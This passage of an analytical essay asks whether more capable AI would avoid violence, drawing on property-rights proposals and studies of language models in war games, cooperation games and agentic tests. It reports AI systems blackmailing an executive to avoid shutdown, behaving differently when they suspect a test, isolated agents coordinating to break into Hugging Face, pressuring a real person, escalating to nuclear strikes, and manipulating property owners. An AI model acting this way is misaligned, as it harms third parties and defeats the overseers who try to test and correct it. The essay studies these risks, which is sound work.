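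This calculation leaves out discounting. With a discount factor of 0.999 from one trade to the next, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so Salib and Goldstein are not always right that discounting would only increase the number of trades needed. Trading is worth more than 5,000 only if the factor is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a year, hardly any agent would be patient enough. If they trade every day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so the problem may not be serious, but the argument works only if trade is frequent or each deal is valuable.

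Fear can still cause a war. If each side expects the other to attack, both will attack, even if they would gain far more from trade. Suppose they choose once, at the start, between attacking and trading permanently. If trading is worth 6,000 to each, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trading is worth 10,000, 17% is enough, but at 5,001 a side would have to be almost certain. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AIs the rights early, while people could still take everything an AI produces, because giving up that power would show that people meant to cooperate.

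There is also evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries have had less religious violence in modern times. In an experiment before an election, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but come from people who already had a lot in common and could hurt each other.

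Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails if human work loses its value, or if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. If an AI could win while losing almost nothing, they write, "We are dead either way." They also accept that the rights they propose might make things worse by postponing a fight until the AI is rich enough to win it.

To prevent this, they would bar AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from spending money on weapons or political influence. They also suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. That would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people, who can live without such chips.

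### When the AI is stronger than the courts

An AI stronger than the police could ignore a judge, but this might not matter much for small deals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an agent that cheats an honest partner gets 5 instead of 3 when no court will intervene, and both get 1 if neither delivers. In repeated deals where one act of cheating ends all trust, an AI with a discount factor above 0.5 does better by staying honest. Ordinary shops rely on the same incentive, since few customers would sue over a loaf of bread.

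A stronger AI could take everything at once and then have no need for further deals. Salib and Goldstein keep the gain from an attack at 5,000, but a stronger AI would gain more because it would be more likely to win, would lose less in winning, and could put what it seized to better use. If the gain rose to 50,000 and each trade was still worth 3, the discount factor from one trade to the next would have to exceed 0.99994 for continued trade to be worth more than an attack. So the rules would do least to restrain the strongest AIs, the AIs people most need protection from.

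Other AI systems might enforce the rules. If thousands of them owned property, each might worry that an attack on human property would make its own less secure. This is probably the best reason to hope that property law could outlast human control of it. But agents can respect each other's property without respecting everyone's. Leeson also studied early eighteenth-century pirates, whose crews elected their captains and mostly followed the written rules they had agreed on for dividing loot, even as they robbed everyone else.

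People would also have to keep their side of the bargain. Salib and Goldstein, like Finnveden, recognise that a government might tax AI systems so heavily that their rights became worthless. They answer that foreign companies can't vote either, but few governments tax them into ruin because the companies would stop doing business there. Governments have not always shown this restraint. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued the richest merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal as a result.

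Thompson's formula can also describe this risk if the roles are reversed, so that a government decides whether to tax a rich AI or seize its fortune. If the fortune is worth 1,000, taxing it brings in 60 a year, and the government could collect only 10 a year after a seizure, the government needs a discount factor of at least 0.95 to leave the fortune alone. A politician who faces an election next year may not be that patient. The temptation to seize the fortune grows with its size relative to the yearly tax.

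An AI that expected this could hide its assets, buy political protection or attack while it still could, just as a declining state may start a war before its rival gets stronger. Constitutional protection for AI property would reassure it somewhat, but voters who owned little themselves might not tolerate that protection for long.

### Why people keep norms

Most people don't steal, even though they have plenty of opportunities. In the comments under Barnett's post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, people disagreed about the reason. One view is that people keep norms because breaking them usually backfires, as when thieves go to prison or cheats lose friends and customers. The other is that people keep norms because they care about the norms themselves, or about those who would get hurt.

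There is evidence for both views. When the Montreal police went on strike for a day in 1969, robbers held up several banks and crowds looted dozens of shops. Yet most of the city's residents stayed at home or went about their business. In 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues reported handing in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at places like banks and hotels in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet had no money in it and 51% of the time when it did. If only fear of getting caught had restrained the staff, adding money should have made them less honest.

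If people follow norms mainly because breaking them fails, an AI with the same motive might follow them for years and stop once it was strong enough to break them successfully. Nobody could predict this well from its earlier behaviour, because an AI that cared about the norms would behave the same way until then.

If people follow norms mainly because they care about others, an AI could do so too, and it might keep following them even when nobody could stop it from breaking them. But we would first have to build an AI that cares about others. Legal rights give an AI reasons to cooperate but don't make it care about others.

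Punishment itself may depend on people who care. Suppose five people in a hundred would rob anyone they could. The other 95 can control them because most police officers turn down bribes and most witnesses tell the truth. If nearly all the powerful agents in a society were like the five, it is less clear who would make the system work. They might still enforce rules that suited them, as the pirates did.

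Some norms protect the weak because the strong expect to be weak one day. Workers could vote to take pensioners' savings, but they hope to retire themselves. An AI will never be an elderly human, but it might expect newer and stronger AI systems to overtake it, and so want a general rule against robbing those who have fallen behind. The rule would help people if the newer systems saw people as covered by it, and if breaking it once would weaken it. An AI could also try to prevent anyone from building a successor, and if it succeeded, it would not need the rule.

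### Losing everything legally

AI systems could respect every property right and still end up owning nearly everything. Suppose that they own 5% of all capital and people own 95%, and that AI capital grows by 30% a year while human capital grows by 5%. The AI systems will own more than half after 14 years and about 97% after 30, even though human wealth will have more than quadrupled over those 30 years.

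Being richer wouldn't guarantee people a place to live. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and owns a house on land worth $300,000 would pay $3,000 a year in tax on the land at a 1% rate. If AI companies bid the price of that land up to $10 million, the tax would rise to $100,000, twice the owner's income. The owner would have to sell and would leave with a fortune, but land elsewhere might have become just as expensive.

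Legislators can also change who owns what. In 1887, the United States Congress passed a law that divided land held by Native American tribes into individual plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. Many of the Native Americans who received plots sold them or lost them through unpaid taxes and fraud. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. The army had already defeated the tribes, so most of this transfer took little fighting. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, objected that such a division broke a treaty, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress was free to break it.

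An AI could get similar laws without winning an election, by paying lobbyists, funding sympathetic candidates or offering legislators free help with drafting bills. Salib and Goldstein's ban on buying political influence would make this harder, but the legislators the AI was trying to influence could repeal it. A more persuasive AI would also have less need to pay them.

A highly capable agent could also manipulate owners one at a time. A farmer who gets legal, financial and medical advice from AI systems may sell the farm because those systems all recommend it. If the buyer controls them, the sale is a kind of fraud, but the farmer may never find out. By the definitions used here, this is neither violence nor coercion, because nobody has harmed or threatened the farmer. The agent could therefore avoid violence, as premise 2 predicts, and people could still lose everything they own.

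People could defend themselves by putting part of their land in trusts that nobody is allowed to sell, or by paying for a second opinion from an AI system that the buyer doesn't control. Legal changes also tend to be slower and more public than a surprise attack, so people would have more time to notice what was happening and vote to reverse it. But this would give an AI that was good at manipulation a reason to manipulate voters first.

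## What AI systems have done so far

AI systems can now plan, bargain and make threats, so researchers can test parts of the argument on them. Researchers can put the same system in the same crisis hundreds of times, which they can't do with a head of state. Most of these tests use language models, AI systems that learn mainly from human writing and respond in text. The violence in the tests is simulated, and none of the models is a superintelligence.

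### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, make decisions for countries in simulated conflicts. All five escalated early, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models in 2025, so a year of improvement in the models' abilities had not removed the problem.

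*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a longer game and three more recent models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then chose their actual action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

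Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for use against armies, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action that the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

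However, the rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. The victory conditions didn't count deaths. A player who wanted to win had good reason to use nuclear weapons, so the models may have understood the game quite well. Payne's results therefore suggest that these models will use extreme violence in a simulation where it works, but they don't show that capable models misjudge the costs of violence.

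In his games, the model that forecast its opponents most accurately was not the most peaceful. The models predicted each other's moves on a scale of escalation that ran up to 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, more than either of the others. GPT-5.2 tended to expect its opponents to be milder than they were, and it was the most restrained. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern.

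GPT-5.2's restraint depended heavily on the situation. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have affected its behavior too. Payne suspects that the restraint came from training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer mild answers, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

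If he is right, GPT-5.2 held back out of trained habit, not because it had calculated that violence would fail. It kept holding back even while it was losing. Such a habit could be safer than a calculation because it doesn't depend on violence being a bad strategy. But tests without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look much more peaceful than it was.

The models may also have been playing a role. Payne told the model leading one of the countries that its leader was unpredictable, ambitious and willing to take risks, and models in that role wrote about exploiting their reputation for unpredictability. He answers that each model played both countries and kept its own style in both, which is a good reason to think the roles don't explain the differences between models. But all three could still have been writing the kind of crisis they had learned about from Cold War literature.

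Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked single questions and offered no prize for winning. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios, all written by experts in international relations. In about half the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis or conflict, and the model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The models recommended a nuclear option, usually a threat, in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

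Much of the difference between 1.9% and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a share of decisions and the second is a share of games. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 45% of games would include at least one. An AI adviser that almost never recommends a nuclear attack could still be quite likely to recommend one during a long crisis.

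### Deadlines, communication and newer models

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of a known ending more directly than Payne did. It covers 320 games with four models, 80 for each version of the rules.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Basic game | 65% |
| Several rival powers | 81.3% |
| Players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds | 100% |
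| Players can communicate | 42.5% |

Game theorists have a standard explanation for the third row. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so each player expects an attack then. That makes good behaviour in the ninth round pointless, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Human experiments with repeated games fit this explanation, since intelligent players cooperated more only when they could expect several more rounds.

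These results support the original argument for agents that will meet again. The models fought less when they could talk, and they fought every time when they knew when retaliation would end. But a far stronger agent might end the game by disarming everyone else, and it would then be in much the same position as a player in the tenth round. The four models also differed a lot, and GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its games across all four versions.

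People escalate in simulated crises too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with human participants and found that both chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first. The humans were somewhere in the middle of the models' range. Some of the escalation in these studies therefore probably comes from the scenarios rather than the models.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight more recent models in a simulated dispute between allies over Greenland, and recorded about 108,000 actions. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escalated the most and Claude Opus 4.7 the least. Every model escalated more in the conditions that involved coercion. Their behaviour also changed with the language of the prompt and the legal rules that applied.

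An older and weaker Claude model had been the readiest of Payne's three to use nuclear weapons. The newer model's more peaceful play may not be due to its greater ability, because the two studies used different games and Anthropic had trained the two models differently. Developers usually improve a model's abilities and its behavior at the same time. To measure the effect of ability alone, researchers would need to compare models with different abilities but the same training in how to behave, and none of these studies does that.

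### Reasoning and generosity

Cooperation games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can have the same model reason for longer before it answers. Suppose four players have 100 points each and can keep them or put them into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and shares equally. Each player ends up with 200 if everyone contributes everything, and 100 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps all their points while the other three contribute everything ends up with 250.

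*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a single-round game of this type, with 100 trials for each version. Instructing the model to reason in five or six steps before deciding reduced its rate of cooperation by about 60%. With 15 steps, it cooperated in a third of the trials. It also cooperated less when it had to reconsider its first answer.

In a game played only once, a player who wants only points does best by keeping everything. GPT-4o moved closer to this selfish choice as it reasoned more, as an instrumentally rational agent would if its goal were points. The model seems to have been generous by default and to have become less generous through reasoning.

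*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The models played games with repeated rounds, in which they could join a group whose members could punish or reward each other. The ordinary models almost never free-rode on other players' contributions. The reasoning models free-rode much more often, joined the group less often, and earned less.

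So in the repeated games, the reasoning models did worse even for themselves. A defender of the original argument could say that better reasoners would have seen that contributing earns more in the long run. That may be right, as the high-scoring groups in the human experiments did learn to cooperate. But it would mean that better reasoning can at first make agents behave worse, because they can notice a selfish gain before they are able to foresee its consequences.

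In other work, cooperation depended more on the particular model. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which produced nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with opponents who took advantage of them. Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated, and Claude adapted to each opponent. All of these models were capable, so their makers' training choices probably mattered more than small differences in ability.

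### Blackmail in an imaginary office

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether models would harm the companies they worked for. It gave 16 models from several developers jobs at fictional companies, with access to company email. In the best-known scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. In 96% of trials, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. This was nonviolent coercion by the definitions used here.

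*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage from Anthropic's post saying that models from every major developer Anthropic tested were sometimes willing to do harm, including, in extreme scenarios, taking actions that could lead to someone's death. The passage attributes this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. Within the story, the models found that blackmail was a sensible way to avoid being shut down, whereas the original argument treats harmful acts as mistakes.

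Critics called the scenario contrived. Real companies rarely let a model find a plan to shut it down and a way to stop that plan in the same batch of emails, with few other options. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given the models few alternatives, and that placing the key facts so close together might have made blackmail an obvious choice. The criticism is a good reason not to expect a 96% blackmail rate in ordinary offices. It is less reassuring about agents that look for leverage themselves, because they would not need anyone to place the facts together.

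The models might also have suspected a test and played along with the story. Anthropic checked this by sorting Claude Opus 4's trials by what the model wrote about its situation. It blackmailed someone in about 55% of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Something in the scenarios could have affected both what the model wrote and whether it chose blackmail, so this doesn't prove that suspicion improved its behaviour. But if the model had been blackmailing people just to play along, we would expect more blackmail in the trials in which it wrote that it was in a test.

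Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model can recognise a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model hardly ever misbehaved in scenarios like these, but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers weakened the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some cases. Better training may well have made the model safer, but its test results probably overstate the improvement.

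### Intrusion and pressure on real people

Anthropic knew of no similar cases in real use when it published the blackmail experiments. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that were being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test scored them.

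Nobody was physically hurt in this intrusion. The agents were in a hacking test, so breaking into computers was part of their task, though breaking into Hugging Face was not. The case is still relevant to how agents act when taking something looks useful. Hugging Face had done nothing to threaten the agents, but it had something that could help with the test, and they broke in to get it.

People discovered the attack within days. An agent that had foreseen this might have left Hugging Face alone, as premise 2 predicts, or looked for a way to avoid discovery. The agents also cooperated with each other on a large scale against an outsider, so we can't tell from experiments in which AI systems cooperate in games whether they would cooperate with humans.

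In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that AI agents had pressured a real person who maintains software. Pressure counts as coercion only if it includes a threat of harm. It is much milder than violence, but an agent that pressures people to get its way is already treating them as obstacles.

### When persuasion works better than force

AI systems are already very good at persuasion, which is an alternative to force. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

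In the opening example, peace was worth 20 and the agent attacked only if its chance of winning was above 60%. If persuasion raised the value of peace to 60, it would attack only if that chance was above 80%. This is probably the best evidence from AI systems that greater ability can make violence less attractive.

It doesn't help much against an agent that is almost certain to win. Some things are hard to get by asking, and people who happily donate to a charity may still refuse to give up their homes. We also can't tell from the finding whether the people who gave money were later glad they did.

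### Do more capable models behave more consistently?

The argument depends on a capable agent weighing costs and benefits in roughly the same way each time, which current models often don't do. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. They used a setting that adds some randomness to the models' answers, so some variation is expected. But a government that asked one of these models whether to threaten nuclear war could easily get a different answer by asking again.

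Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether this inconsistency disappears as models improve. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A driver who always parks a metre too far to the left has high bias, while one who parks a metre too far to the left or right at random has high variance. Hägele and colleagues measured the fraction of total error that came from variance and called it error-incoherence. Most of the error would be bias if a model consistently pursued the wrong goal, and variance if it were what they call a "hot mess".

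Researchers tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance between attempts. The same thing happened when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to arise only because models reason for longer about hard questions.

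The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family of models, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, a smaller share of their remaining error was random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed about the same or rose slightly, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance), which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to move towards it reliably.

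Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complicated tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, we can't rely on such a system to avoid violence just because it recognizes that violence is a poor choice, since it may not act on that judgment. It would also be less likely to carry out a long, careful plan against us.

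The conclusion drew a lot of criticism on LessWrong. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that a model can have very small errors that are nearly all random. Here is a made-up example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share that is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Stronger model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |

The stronger model has less of both kinds of error but is far more incoherent by this measure. An agent that made almost no errors could be extremely dangerous, whatever share of them was random. RobertM also argued that the larger models were at least as coherent as the smaller ones in most of the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the main experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, since other explanations would also fit the results.

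One of the researchers replied in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He apologised for parts of the paper's blog post, and the team revised it to clarify what they had measured. But he defended the main result, and said he would much rather face a model whose failures differed from copy to copy than one that failed the same way every time. That seems right for two models with equally large errors, because copies that fail differently will be less able to work together. But his preference doesn't answer the objection that a stronger model may have few errors left.

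These results are also hard to apply to violence because Hägele and colleagues measured errors against the goals that the tests set, such as the right answer to a science question. They write that if developers trained a model towards a badly chosen goal, systematic error might come to dominate as the model improved. An agent that attacked somebody to serve the goal it had learned would not be making a mistake by its own standards. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like this than like a random failure, since hundreds of agents took part and METR could identify a purpose.

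Random behaviour isn't necessarily peaceful either. If one copy of an agent has a 1% chance of starting a fight, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent copies will. A more capable agent could also reduce its own randomness. The researchers found that averaging several attempts at a question lowers the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but doesn't change the bias. An agent that considered a plan ten times before acting could remove most of its random error this way, though it couldn't go back and redo an action it had already taken.

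### An AI trained alone in a world with others

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to doubt that greater ability brings cooperation. Developers train and test most AI systems on data and exams that don't react to them, unlike people, governments and other AI systems. Trivedi and colleagues call a system "solipsistic" if its designers treated everyone else as a fixed part of its environment, and they argue that making such a system more capable won't teach it to cooperate.

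In one hypothetical case, AI booking systems learn to reserve restaurant tables nobody has asked for, to have some ready for their users. A restaurant with 100 tables finds that a fifth of its bookings are fake, so it starts accepting 125 bookings because it expects only 100 parties to turn up. Real customers then find it harder to rely on a booking, so the AI systems make more fake ones, and the restaurant accepts still more. In the end, some restaurants have empty tables and others turn people away. Each system does what its designers asked, and none uses violence.

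Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of exploitation self-undermining, because other people change their behaviour in response and the trick stops working. A more capable system exploits a pattern more thoroughly, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to change. This partly supports the original argument, because taking advantage of people often stops benefiting the exploiter.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that greater intelligence would enable a system to predict how everyone would respond and allow for it. A new and powerful system creates situations that have never occurred, so there is no data about them. People who know that a system is predicting them may change what they do. There are also far too many combinations of people, institutions and machines to work through. They add that even correct predictions would not make a system's decisions legitimate, since people in an open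 society expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

Trivedi and colleagues also consider whether competition would produce cooperation without any special effort, because customers and regulators would reject systems that behaved badly. They reply that this works only when the same parties keep meeting, can recognise each other and can punish cheats. Companies can retrain an AI system or hide who runs it, so its partners may not know who they are dealing with. Trivedi and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Tonini and Galke in which competition between groups made language models cooperate, but note that it used repeated games with identifiable partners.

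When AI systems cooperate with each other, they may harm other people. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that set prices for competing sellers settled on high prices without being told to collude. The sellers gained by avoiding a price war, but their customers paid more.

Their paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Its conclusion depends partly on an unusual definition of cooperation as the process by which a society chooses good arrangements over bad ones. A system could follow every law and keep every promise and still be uncooperative in this sense. The claim that exploitation undermines itself also assumes that other people can still respond. The restaurant can change its booking policy, but the people of a country that an AI had disarmed might have no way to make exploiting them less profitable.
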